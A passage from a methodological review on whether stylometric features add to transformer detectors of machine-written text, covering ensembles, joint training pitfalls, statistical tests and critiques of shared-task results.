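| RoBERTa and features | 91.1% | 0.961 | 6.4% |
| RoBERTa and altered-text score | 92.0% | 0.969 | 8.6% |
| All three, equal weights | 92.5% | 0.967 | |
| All three, chosen weights | 94.2% | 0.978 | 5.8% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the stylometric features are present, so they come close to isolating the effect of that branch. With the features, accuracy rises by 1.9 points and AUROC by 0.016. The altered-text score improves RoBERTa more than the features do. Kristanto and colleagues obtained the two-part results by removing a branch from the full ensemble and rescaling the remaining weights, so weights chosen for each pair might do better.

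However, the gain may not come from style. One of the five features is perplexity, which the researchers computed with a simple language model they trained on human text. The test texts also average between 550 and 610 words, so the features may add information from text beyond RoBERTa's 512-token limit.

Genre is a more serious problem. Every human test text comes from a scientific article, whereas the prompts for the machine texts asked for argumentative essays, technical explanations, short answers and stories. The human training texts also included scientific abstracts. A classifier that recognised scientific prose would therefore appear to recognise human authors. According to the paper, the stylometric branch recognises patterns typical of such prose, which could explain much of the fall in false positives.

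The published figures are also inconsistent. RoBERTa's detection rates for the three kinds of machine text average 84.5% when weighted by the number of texts, but its reported overall recall is 90.1%. For the features alone, the stated precision and recall imply an F1 of 0.724 instead of the reported 0.780.

The theoretical argument for averaging also needs a correction. Averaging two scores gives a lower variance than either score alone only if their correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. The paper claims that some set of weights always achieves this if the detectors are imperfectly correlated and use different information. But if two scores have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the ratio is 0.5, and at a correlation of 0.6 any positive weight on the second score raises the variance above 1.

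A weighted average also rules out the negative weights that the bell-curve model sometimes requires. Stacking removes this restriction by training a second classifier to learn weights for the probabilities. Kristanto and colleagues tried stacking with logistic regression and found no consistent advantage over the weighted average. It sometimes overfitted the validation data.

Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, entered the PAN competition with a stacked system, in which logistic regression combined the probabilities from DeBERTa, boosted decision trees and an SVM trained on short sequences of words and characters. The trees used 44 style features, word and character sequences and, where available, GPT-2 perplexity. A final step adjusted the combined probabilities to match the observed frequencies. The system had an AUROC of 0.891 and finished seventh. The paper gives no result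 for DeBERTa alone, so the contribution of the style features is unknown.

With separate classifiers, a researcher can replace one without retraining the others, the features cannot interfere with the encoder's training, and the plain detector's score remains available for comparison. But each classifier passes only one number to the final step, so that step cannot learn, for example, that a particular feature matters only in legal prose.

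### Training the encoder and the join

*Feature-Augmented Transformers* trains the encoder and the feature layers jointly, so the encoder can adapt to the features and focus on texts that the features misclassify. The combined detector therefore has a different encoder from the plain detector, and a difference in their scores may have little to do with the features as inputs.

Kumarage and colleagues instead fine-tuned RoBERTa first and then extracted its CLS vectors for the joined network. Freezing the encoder saves computation, because a program computes each vector only once, and it lets both detectors share the same encoder. A researcher can fine-tune the encoder on, say, 80% of the training texts and train the later layers on the other 20%, so that those layers can learn to use the features to correct the encoder's errors.

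Stacking needs similar care. Suppose an encoder classifies 99.9% of its training texts correctly but only 85% of new ones. A second classifier fitted to the training predictions would learn to rely on the encoder almost completely. The usual remedy is to divide the training texts into five parts, train the encoder on four and record its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. The second classifier then learns from predictions on texts that the encoder had not seen in training. Finally, the researcher trains an encoder on all the texts, for a total of six training runs.

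A random split is not enough if the detector has to work on unfamiliar text, because each part would contain the same genres and generators and the encoder would still look more reliable than it is. Withholding a whole domain or generator in each round gives the second classifier a more realistic measure of the encoder's reliability. Kristanto and colleagues partly did this with a validation set that included student essays and a generator, neither of which appeared in training.

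Condrey gives an example of misleading validation scores from another task in the same competition, which was to judge whether an AI system's reasoning was safe. A fine-tuned transformer had the highest validation F1, 0.834, but scored 0.448 on the test set. The F1 of a simpler classifier using word frequencies fell from 0.793 to 0.500.

### Texts longer than the encoder's limit

In the first step of the worked example, truncation removed about a third of the essay's tokens. Truncation is simple, but the two branches may then cover different stretches of text. A second option is to divide the essay into overlapping windows, run the encoder on each and average the resulting vectors or probabilities. The program should still compute the features from the whole essay, because values from short windows are noisy. A third option is to use an encoder with a longer input limit.

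For a fair comparison, the plain detector needs the same treatment, whichever option a researcher chooses.

### Unscaled and extreme features

If the features aren't scaled, one of them can outweigh the rest of the vector. Suppose the representation has 768 numbers, each about 0.5 in size, and the word count is 600. With random starting weights, the word count contributes about 43 times as much to a unit's total as the whole representation does. Training also becomes unstable, because changing the word count's weight by 0.001 shifts the total by 0.6. The usual symptoms are scores that follow text length and a training loss that fluctuates or stays near 0.69, the loss from giving every text a probability of 0.5.

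Layer normalisation can hide this mistake. If one feature is 600 and the others are close to 1, the output of the first feature layer is almost 600 times that feature's weights. Normalisation removes the factor of 600, which leaves nearly the same 128 numbers for every text. Training then looks normal, but the feature branch carries almost no information. Comparing the branch's output across a few different texts reveals the problem.

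Features can still take extreme values after scaling. A poem without full stops may count as one 150-word sentence. If the training texts have a median sentence length of 20 words and an interquartile range of 8, the scaled value is about 16, far outside the range the later layers were trained on. Mady and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their gated detector, which in one configuration caught 38.1% of machine-written poems with the feature branch and 87.9% without it. Capping scaled values, for example at −3 and 3, would limit their effect.

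### Features without influence

A joined network can also end up barely using the features. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) studies networks that take several kinds of input, such as images and text, and proposes that training makes them rely mainly on whichever input they can learn from fastest. *Modality Competition* (2022) derives a similar effect mathematically, in which joint training quickly picks up the useful patterns in one input and barely discovers those in the others. It is not obvious which side of a combined detector learns faster, because the encoder starts with extensive knowledge of language but the feature layers may have a much higher learning rate.

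Mady and colleagues checked for this failure by switching off the feature branch of a trained detector on 20,000 texts. The margin between the outputs for "machine" and "human" moved by 1.751 on average, but the detector's accuracy barely changed. AUROC was 0.99326 with the branch and 0.99336 without it, and the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by only 0.4 points when the branch was off. The researchers explain that most margins were already too large for the shift to matter. A change in the detector's outputs is therefore weak evidence that the features help it classify texts.

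The same experiment shows that setting the features to zero does not remove their branch from the detector. The layer that expands the features adds a constant, so its output is not zero even when every input is. In this detector, that constant shifted the margin by 0.172. Removing the branch requires setting its output to zero.

### An overfitted encoder

A joined detector can also rely too heavily on an overfitted encoder. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) reports a clear case, found by rebuilding an entry from AuTexTification, a 2023 competition. The competition's training texts were legal documents, tweets and wiki articles, and its test texts were news and reviews. The entry joined the outputs of a fine-tuned encoder and of a network that takes as input how predictable each token is to several language models. The table gives macro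 F1 on the English test for the rebuilt version and for the original team's published code.

| Detector | Rebuilt version | Original code |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0.564 | 0.584 |
| Predictability network alone | 0.887 | 0.850 |
| Both joined | 0.810 | 0.603 |

Adding the encoder lowered the score by 8 points in one version and 25 in the other. The predictability scores come from language models and are not stylometric features, but an overfitted encoder could similarly hurt a detector that combines it with stylometric features.

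Validation data from the training domains did not reveal the problem. When Skurla and colleagues switched to a multilingual version of DeBERTa, the joined detector scored 0.952 on the validation data and 0.708 on the test. The sign of this problem is that a joined detector scores worse on unfamiliar text than one of its branches.

The researchers also built a version without the encoder, in which a random forest combined the predictability network's probabilities with linguistic features of the whole document. It averaged 0.875 over three seeds, compared with 0.788 for the version with the original encoder.

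## Testing whether the features made the difference

A combined detector can beat a published plain detector because it has a larger encoder, more training data, a better threshold or a lucky training run. A researcher has to rule out these explanations before crediting the features. The steps below do that, and a reader can also use them to audit a paper.

1. Train a plain detector with the same encoder, training texts and input length, and give both detectors the same number of tuning trials.
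2. Choose the features, loss weights, stopping point and threshold without looking at the test domains.
3. Report AUROC for each test domain, along with balanced accuracy and the false-positive rate at the fixed threshold.
4. Train control versions that replace the stylometric features with something else.
5. Repeat each training run with several seeds (the numbers that fix its randomness), and check that the gain exceeds chance variation in both the runs and the test texts.

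### A matched plain detector

Changing the encoder alone can produce a gain about as large as those reported for features. When Mady and colleagues replaced the base version of DeBERTa with the large one and kept the data, settings and seed the same, balanced accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.6%. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* reports that adding 30 features to BERT raised balanced accuracy by 2.3 points.

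Both detectors should also start from the same checkpoint (saved pretrained weights). In one set of fine-tuning runs in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in results.

A fair comparison also requires tuning both detectors equally. If a researcher tries 20 learning rates for the combined detector but takes the plain detector's learning rate from an earlier paper, any gain may come from the tuning rather than the features.

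### Choices made without the test domains

*Feature-Augmented Transformers* follows good practice here, since its researchers used only training and validation data to choose the features and the threshold.

Researchers can still choose the wrong detector if their validation texts resemble the training texts. On Mady and colleagues' validation texts, RoBERTa caught 85.3% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate and BERT caught 76.1%, but on RAID's hidden test, RoBERTa caught 71.2% and BERT 90.5%. A safer design reserves some domains for validation alone. With ten domains, a researcher could train on six, make all choices using two and test on the last two, then repeat the process with the domains rotated.

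The mix of validation texts matters too. In an early version of Mady and colleagues' detector, texts from MAGE made up 62.6% of the validation set but only about 34% of the training data. Training stopped at a point that suited MAGE, and balanced accuracy on paraphrased, summarised and translated texts was about three points lower than in the previous version.

### Why one measure is not enough

If adding the features raises balanced accuracy but not AUROC, changing the plain detector's threshold might improve it as much. The choice of false-positive rate can also reverse the conclusion. Mady and colleagues compared detectors with and without features under four conditions: cleaning up disguised characters in the training texts, the test texts, both or neither. The features lowered recall in all four conditions at a 1% false-positive rate, by 0.1 to 7.1 points, but raised it in all four at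 5%, by 0.01 to 6.6 points.

Results for each domain can reveal losses that an average hides. With cleaning at both stages, the features lowered the overall detection rate by 7.1 points at a 1% false-positive rate, but the loss on poetry, described earlier, was much larger. That loss nearly disappeared at a 5% false-positive rate, where the detector caught 98.5% of machine-written poems with the features and 98.6% without them.

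### Controls

One control is to give each text the feature values of another text chosen at random, in both training and testing. The detector keeps its extra layers, but the values no longer describe the text. If this detector still beats one without the features, the gain comes from the larger network or from a side effect on training. The shuffle has to mix human and machine texts, because if machine texts only received values from other machine texts, the features would still reveal the label.

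Shuffling the feature values in a trained detector measures how much that detector depends on them. It doesn't show whether the features improved detection, because a detector trained without them might learn to do just as well. When Mady and colleagues trained a version without the feature branch, it scored 92.30%, compared with 92.31% for the version with it.

A second control replaces the features with the word count. If this produces the same gain, the features may only reflect how the dataset was built. The researcher should also repeat the test on human and machine texts of similar length. Genre and how well prepared the writer was may also distort the result, but *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* points out that papers almost never test how a feature responds to either. If a feature differs as much between prepared and unprepared human writing as between human and machine writing,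 it's weak evidence of authorship.

Combining almost any two good detectors tends to help, so a third control replaces the features with a second plain transformer. The researcher trains it with a different seed and averages the two scores. For a joined network, the researcher instead appends the second encoder's representation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that language models differing only in their starting weights, or only in the order of their training data, already provide most of the benefit of ensembling.

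In the earlier bell-curve model, this control can produce a slightly larger gain than the features. Adding a feature-based score that had a correlation of 0.3 with the neural score raised AUROC from 0.961 to 0.968. Adding a second plain detector as good as the first would raise it to 0.969, even if their scores had a correlation of 0.8.

Finally, the researcher should add perplexity and the stylometric features separately as well as together, which Kristanto and colleagues did not do. The following invented results, averaged over many seeds, show how to read a full set of controls.

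| Detector | Balanced accuracy on test domains | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.0% | |
| Plain + shuffled features | 84.2% | 0.2 |
| Plain + word count | 85.0% | 1.0 |
| Two plain transformers | 85.1% | 1.1 |
| Plain + stylometric features | 85.2% | 1.2 |
| Plain + perplexity | 85.5% | 1.5 |
| Plain + perplexity and stylometric features | 86.0% | 2.0 |

The stylometric features add only 0.2 points more than the word count does, 0.1 more than a second transformer does, and 0.5 points once perplexity is included. Reporting only the first and last rows would make hand-crafted features appear to add two points.

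### Chance in the test texts

Suppose a plain detector makes 100 errors on 2,000 test texts and a combined detector makes 90, so accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.5%. Whether this gain could be luck depends on how many errors the two detectors share. The table shows two possible overlaps.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors wrong | 50 | 88 |
| Only the plain detector wrong (fixed) | 50 | 12 |
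| Only the combined detector wrong (broken) | 40 | 2 |
| Both right | 1,860 | 1,898 |

McNemar's test uses only the texts that the combined detector fixes or breaks. If the two detectors were equally accurate, each of these texts would be as likely to be fixed as broken, like a coin toss. With *b* texts fixed and *c* broken, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

as Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) gives it. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In case A, the statistic is 10²/90, or 1.11. The p-value, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally accurate detectors, is about 0.29. Ten fewer errors are therefore well within the range of luck. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives a version that subtracts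 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring, because counts are whole numbers. It lowers the statistic to 0.90 and raises p to 0.34.

Case B has only 14 disagreements, too few for this approximation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which applies McNemar's test to detectors of machine-written reviews, switches to an exact calculation below 25. The chance of two or fewer heads in 14 coin tosses is

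(1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.0065

Doubling this to cover both directions gives p = 0.013. The improvement is still ten errors, but in this case it is unlikely to be due to chance. A test that treated the two error rates as coming from separate sets of texts would give p = 0.46 in both cases.

Case A is more typical of joint training, which produces a different encoder and so changes many decisions. Case B could arise when a researcher freezes the encoder and adds a small correction based on the features.

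The researcher should also run the test separately on human and machine texts. If the 12 fixed texts in case B were machine-written and the two broken ones were human-written, the overall result would be significant even though the detector wrongly flagged more human texts.

A non-significant result does not prove the features are useless. At case A's rate of disagreement, a true gain of half a point would need about 14,000 test texts for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 2,000 texts, only a measured gain above 0.93 points would be significant, so any significant gain would be at least 1.86 times the true one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that experiments too small for the effects they study are common in natural language processing, and warns that their significant findings tend to exaggerate those effects. The size of the gain and its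 margin of error therefore matter as much as the p-value.

McNemar's test applies to right-or-wrong decisions, not to AUROC or F1. For F1, *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* uses a randomisation test. A program swaps the two detectors' decisions on randomly chosen texts, recomputes the difference in F1 and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. For AUROC, a paired bootstrap is simpler. The program draws 2,000 texts from the test set, allowing repeats, and records the difference in AUROC on that sample. After 10,000 such samples, the range of the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval.

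All these tests assume that the test texts are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) says this is rarely true of language data. RAID, for instance, contains 13,371 human articles in twelve versions each, and most of the versions are deliberately altered. Counting every version as a separate text makes a result look far more certain than it is. The bootstrap can allow for this by resampling whole articles, with all their versions.

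### Chance in the training run

McNemar's test compares two trained detectors. That is enough for a school choosing between them, but a paper that recommends adding features makes a claim about a method, and another training run could give a different result. Dietterich warns that the test does not measure variation from the training data or from randomness in training, and should be used only where both sources of variation are small.

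Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, changing only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. On the task with 67,000 training examples, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.28 points. On the other three, which had between 2,500 and 8,600 examples, the standard deviation was 6 to 10 points, partly because some runs failed to learn at all.

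A larger test set does not always reduce the variation between runs by much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that unlimited test data would reduce these to 0.21 and 2.08, so nearly all the larger model's variation came from real differences between runs.

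Results can vary much more between seeds on unfamiliar text. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on familiar sentences, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". One seed may therefore be enough for an in-domain comparison but not for a claim about distribution shift.

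The invented results below are for two detectors on unfamiliar domains, with equal numbers of human and machine texts.

| Seed | Plain | Combined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 84.9% | +3.7 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 82.1% | −1.8 |
| 3 | 82.4% | 84.3% | +1.9 |
| 4 | 80.6% | 82.7% | +2.1 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 82.5% | −0.9 |
| Mean | 82.3% | 83.3% | +1.0 |

The average gain is one point, but the 95% confidence interval calculated from the five differences runs from −1.8 to 3.8, so the features may have had no effect. A researcher who used only seed 1 would report a gain of 3.7 points, and one who used only seed 2 would report a loss. With 10,000 test texts, both results would be significant under McNemar's test.

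A rough formula gives the number of runs *n* that each detector needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain *g*, if scores have a standard deviation *s* between seeds:

n = 16 × (s / g)²

In *Feature-Augmented Transformers*, the combined detector's balanced accuracy on M4 had a standard deviation of 1.04 points over five seeds. With that much variation, detecting a one-point gain would take about 17 runs of each detector. Detecting a 2.3-point gain would take about five, slightly more than the sample-size formula gives, because the formula underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs.

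Detecting a gain in recall at a strict false-positive rate takes far more runs. When Mady and colleagues ran one detector with three different seeds, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate differed by up to 10.68 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 6 points. With that much variation, detecting a one-point gain would take more than 500 runs of each detector.

The features lowered recall at the 1% rate in all four conditions, which Mady and colleagues cite as support. But these four comparisons come from only two pairs of training runs, because each detector was tested on both the original and the cleaned texts. Even if the features had no effect, two pairs would agree in direction half the time.

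Varying the seed also captures only part of the variation in results. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that data sampling and the choice of training settings also affect results markedly. If resources allow, researchers should draw a new training sample for each run and train both detectors on it.

Some runs fail completely. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), one of ten RoBERTa runs identified no positive examples correctly. The researcher should decide in advance how to recognise a failed run from its training or validation results, and apply the same rule to both detectors.

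### Common faults in published comparisons

Some papers give the combined detector a stronger encoder than its baseline. *Feature-Augmented Transformers* compares BERT with and without features, but its best detector is DeBERTa with features, and it reports no result for DeBERTa alone. It also reports results from several seeds only for the combined detector.

Reporting the best run inflates a result even if nothing has improved. The best of five runs is expected to be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. *Feature-Augmented Transformers* compares its detector with other systems on M4 using a score of 84.50%, although the detector's average over five seeds was 83.15%. With hundreds of runs, the effect is much larger. On one of Dodge and colleagues' tasks, the best run of BERT scored 77.3%, compared with 70.4% in an earlier paper that used the same model.

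A high leaderboard rank is weak evidence that any one component helps, because the systems differ in encoder, training data and much else. It also may not mean that the system works well on other data. Mady and colleagues tested ADAL, a RAID entry that detects 96.3% of machine texts on that benchmark at a 5% false-positive rate. On three other test sets, its balanced accuracy averaged 55.3%, close to chance.

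Researchers also change several things at once. The best detector in *Feature-Augmented Transformers* has features that include perplexity, and its training penalises errors on human texts 1.5 times as heavily as errors on machine texts. Mady and colleagues withdrew one of their comparisons for a related reason. They had credited text cleaning with a gain of 13 points, but both versions of the detector had trained on cleaned text and one was tested on uncleaned text, so the gap came from that mismatch. They later varied the features, the cleaning of training text and the cleaning of test text in every combination, and found that how much the features lowered the detector's score depended on the cleaning.

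Many papers have no significance test. Dror and colleagues examined 180 experimental papers from a leading language processing conference in 2017 and found that only 63 had one. Of 110 papers that should have corrected for testing on multiple datasets, three did. Without a correction, a researcher who tests useless features on ten independent datasets at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

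## Gains when test texts resemble the training texts

Most published combined detectors beat their plain counterparts on texts like those they were trained on, by a fraction of a point to 36 points. The largest gains come from comparisons with plain detectors that were badly trained or had a badly chosen threshold. The smaller gains are more believable, but they come from single training runs.

### Tweets from GPT-2-era generators

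In 2023, Kumarage and colleagues reported one of the earliest gains. They were concerned about hijacked Twitter accounts being run by language models. They collected human tweets about vaccines, climate change and Covid-19, and used them to fine-tune four small generators, GPT-Neo-1.3B and three sizes of GPT-2. They then grouped tweets into "timelines" of 1, 5, 10 or 20, each all human or all machine-written, and gave each timeline to the detector as a single text.

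The table compares their RoBERTa detector with and without the style features. The last row is for TweepFake, a public dataset of single tweets from older and newer generators.

| Tweets per text | Texts in dataset | Features alone | Plain RoBERTa | RoBERTa and features | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 77.1% | 80.7% | 87.5% | 6.8 | 35% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 91.9% | 94.2% | 2.3 | 28% |
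| 10 | 500 | 90.9% | 92.7% | 96.1% | 3.4 | 47% |
| 20 | 250 | 95.8% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 1.1 | 58% |
| 1 (TweepFake) | | 84.7% | 89.6% | 91.1% | 1.5 | 14% |

Kumarage and colleagues suggest that features help most with short texts because a tweet contains little meaning for the encoder to use. But a count of exclamation marks or hashtags needs no context. Their analysis of feature importance fits this explanation, since punctuation and simple counts of words and sentences mattered most, while lexical richness and readability, which need longer texts, mattered less.

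The accuracy figures only partly support the idea. The gain in points is largest for single tweets, but single tweets also leave the most room for improvement. The features removed the largest share of errors on 20-tweet timelines. The number of examples also changed with length. The researchers kept the total at about 5,000 tweets, which left only 250 timelines of 20 tweets, and hand-written rules should be most useful when training examples are scarce. The 1.1-point gain at that length also amounts to fewer than three more timelines classified correctly, even if all 250 had been in the test set.

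TweepFake is the more serious problem for the explanation. Its texts are just as short, yet the gain was 1.5 points instead of 6.8.

The larger figure is unusually large under the bell-curve model from earlier. If the classes are equal in size, two completely uncorrelated scores with accuracies of 80.7% and 77.1% would combine to give about 87.3%, slightly below the reported 87.5%. On TweepFake, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.5 between the two scores, which is more plausible for two classifiers that use the same few words. The single-tweet result would therefore require RoBERTa to have captured practically nothing that the features measure, although its input includes the same punctuation marks. The model is only approximate. Another explanation is that the plain detector was undertrained, or that the combined detector's four extra layers helped by themselves. The paper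 reports one figure per detector and has no control for the extra layers.

Kumarage and colleagues also tried to find the tweet at which a machine takes over an account. They tracked each feature along timelines of 25 tweets and looked for abrupt changes. When at least 15% of the features changed, their program chose the point where the most features changed. Using the features alone, it found the exact tweet in 82.2% of cases, compared with 79.5% for a method based on the scores of the detector that combined them with the encoder. However, the researchers chose the 15% threshold because it gave the best accuracy.

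### SemEval-2024: features or resampled data

Competition organisers usually provide a baseline, but it seldom uses the same encoder and training as a team's entry. *AI-Writing Detection Using an Ensemble of Transformers and Stylometric Features*, by Mikros, Koursaris and colleagues, describes an entry in AuTexTification 2023. That competition's test genres differed from its training genres, so its scores do not measure in-domain gains.

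SemEval-2024 is a borderline case. Its English track had about 120,000 training texts from five sources, including Wikipedia and Reddit (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024, *SemEval-2024 Task 8*). The development set came from the same five sources but used a new generator, BLOOMZ. The final test was entirely student essays, a new genre, although four of its six generators had also produced training texts. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, was 88.5% accurate on the test, and only 15 of about 125 teams beat it.

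PetKaz, one of those teams, finished 12th with 90.5%. *PetKaz at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Petukhova, Kazakov and Kochmar, 2024) describes how the team joined RoBERTa's CLS vector to ten measures of lexical richness and passed both through a small network. They trained that network on all the machine texts but only those human texts that came from WikiHow. They had noticed that different generators wrote similar how-to guides, and that detectors trained on WikiHow did best.

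Their development results separate the two changes.

| Training data | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa and lexical richness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 74% | 73% | −1 |
| Resampled | 83% | 95% | +12 |

Resampling the training data alone added nine points, and the features alone subtracted one. Together, they added 21. The features therefore contributed to the development gain, but only when combined with resampling.

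The 12-point difference should also be treated with caution because the researchers selected it from many results. They tried six feature sets with each version of the training data and compared the results on the development set. On the resampled data, every feature set without lexical richness lowered accuracy by one or two points. All the machine texts in the development set came from BLOOMZ, so the richness measures may have captured something peculiar to that model's writing.

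The features' contribution on the final test is unknown because the published results do not include RoBERTa alone with resampled training data. PetKaz beat the organisers' baseline by two points, but it mislabelled more human writing. Based on the published precision and recall, it caught 98.6% of machine texts, compared with 84.0% for the baseline, and flagged 18.4% of human essays as machine-written, compared with 6.6%.

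Resampling probably explains much of that trade-off. It raised the share of machine texts in the training data from 47% to 78%, which multiplies the odds of the machine label by about four. In a well-calibrated detector, a text that previously scored 0.2 would now score about 0.5. Simply lowering the decision threshold might therefore have produced much of PetKaz's apparent improvement.

A badly placed threshold matters even more in the other combined entry. In *Team art-nat-HHU at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, Ciccarelli, Genz and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a RoBERTa detector that OpenAI had built for GPT-2 text, using 10,000 of the competition's texts. They then trained two small networks to correct its decisions, one for texts it labelled human and one for texts it labelled machine-written. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 85.5%.

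The 10,000 training texts included 2,000 from each of four generators and only 2,000 from humans. After this training, RoBERTa caught 99.5% of machine essays but also flagged 52% of human ones. The correction networks changed 8,928 labels, 6,275 of them correctly and 2,653 incorrectly. Chance in the test texts can't plausibly explain so large a difference. But the bell-curve model suggests that moving RoBERTa's threshold could have raised balanced accuracy to about 89% without any stylometric features.

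The comparison has other faults. The correction networks trained on the full training set and the development set, so they had seen BLOOMZ texts, which RoBERTa had not. Their 26 inputs included RoBERTa's own outputs and scores from other neural networks for emotion and formality. The finished system was also three points less accurate than the organisers' plain RoBERTa, so adding features to a poorly trained detector worked less well than training the detector properly.

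### Student essays in two languages

*GenAI Content Detection Task 2* (Chowdhury, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the Academic Essay Authenticity Challenge, which asked teams to identify machine-written essays in English and Arabic. The English training set had only 629 human essays and 1,467 machine-written ones. The human essays came from a corpus of writing by non-native speakers, and the machine-written ones came from seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

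AL-Smadi (2025), in *IntegrityAI at GenAI Detection Task 2*, makes one of the more straightforward comparisons from any competition by testing the same encoder with and without seven features. The features raised the F1 of ELECTRA-small from 96.1% to 98.5% in English, and that of AraELECTRA, its Arabic counterpart, from 96.9% to 98.4%.

The English test had 1,130 essays, so if F1 is close to accuracy, errors fell from about 44 to 17. That difference would be significant under McNemar's test even if the two detectors had no errors in common. For Arabic, whether the gain is significant depends on the size of the test set, which AL-Smadi gives as 293 essays and another team gives as 886. The gain is about four essays if the set had 293, which could easily be luck, or about 13 if it had 886, which would be significant.

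Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs. Dodge and colleagues' experiments on small datasets suggest that this variation can be large with only about 2,000 training texts. AL-Smadi reports one score for each version.

Text length is another possible cause, since four of the seven features are raw totals (words, sentences, commas and full stops) and AL-Smadi ran no control for word count. AL-Smadi's best English result, 99.7%, came from a much larger version of ELECTRA with the same features, but there is no score for that version without them.

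*EssayDetect at GenAI Detection Task 2* (Agrahari, Jayant and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger English gains on the same challenge. The table gives macro F1 scores.

| Encoder | Language | Plain | With features | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | English | 0.462 | 0.796 | 33.4 |
| BERT | English | 0.567 | 0.818 | 25.1 |
| DeBERTa | English | 0.617 | 0.978 | 36.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Arabic | 0.919 | 0.941 | 2.3 |
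| AraBERT | Arabic | 0.921 | 0.943 | 2.2 |

The English baselines are too low to be credible measures of what plain detectors can do. RoBERTa's 0.462 is below the 0.478 of the organisers' word-frequency classifier. Giving every text the same label always produces a macro F1 below 0.5, and the researchers say that their plain encoders were biased towards the larger class. Gharib and Elgendy's *RA at GenAI Detection Task 2* reports F1 scores of 0.969 in English and 0.957 in Arabic with fine-tuned transformers. Agrahari and colleagues' best combined detectors score about one point higher in English and one point lower in Arabic.

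Their paper describes two training set-ups with different regularisation and stopping rules, so the features may not be the only difference between the rows with and without them. The combined detector also used a loss that gives more weight to difficult texts, which could itself reduce the bias towards the larger class. The Arabic gains of about two points start from sensible baselines and are close to AL-Smadi's.

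Features also did well without an encoder in this challenge. Indurthi and Varma (2025), in *Tesla at GenAI Detection Task 2*, used only measures of style, complexity, bias and emotion. They placed sixth in English with an F1 of 0.986, ahead of the plain transformers from AL-Smadi and from Gharib and Elgendy. The choice of human writers may explain this result. Language learners' essays differ from a chatbot's fluent English in vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, so the features may partly separate learners from fluent writers.

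### News, abstracts and stories

M-DAIGT, the 2025 competition on news articles and academic abstracts, left almost no room for features to help. Lamsiyah, Ezzini and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of the Multi-Domain Detection of AI-Generated Text Shared Task*, list these official F1 scores:

| Entry | News | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ELECTRA and four features | 0.996 | 0.999 |
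| SVM on word frequencies | 0.990 | |
| DeBERTa and nine features | 0.898 | 1.000 |

The organisers call adding stylometric features a "popular and effective strategy", but their results do not show that it is effective. The results include no encoder tested both with and without the features, and the plain detector won both tasks.

Ordinary training choices also made a large difference among the entries. Zain, Farooqui and Rafi's winning RoBERTa classified almost every news article correctly after four rounds of training. The DeBERTa team reported an accuracy of only 86.0% for RoBERTa on the same task, with larger batches and at most three rounds. This 14-point gap between two versions of one encoder is larger than most of the gains that researchers credit to features. AL-Smadi's ELECTRA entry used features, but it also improved when the detector's own confident predictions on unlabelled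 news articles were added to the training data, which raised its F1 from 0.993 to 0.996.

Defactify, another 2025 competition, used human-written stories and parallel versions by six generators. In *AI-generated Text Detection*, Abburi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) first combined a RoBERTa detector, an encoder called E5, and a network that used word probabilities from GPT-2 models. Replacing the GPT-2-based network with 11 stylometric features raised the test F1 from 0.949 to 0.994.

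This comparison shows that the style features worked better than that particular network, but not how much they added to the encoders. Measuring that requires a comparison with a system that uses only RoBERTa and E5. Abburi and colleagues describe that system's performance as "comparable" to the original system's but give no figure. If they meant on the test set, the features added about 4.5 points. On the validation set, all three systems in their results had an F1 of 1.0, so comparable performance there would be little evidence of how much the features added.

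The class balance may also inflate the scores. About 86% of the training texts were machine-written. If the test set had the same mix and the score is F1 for the machine class, a program that labeled every text machine-written would score 0.92.

### A negative result with the wrong baseline

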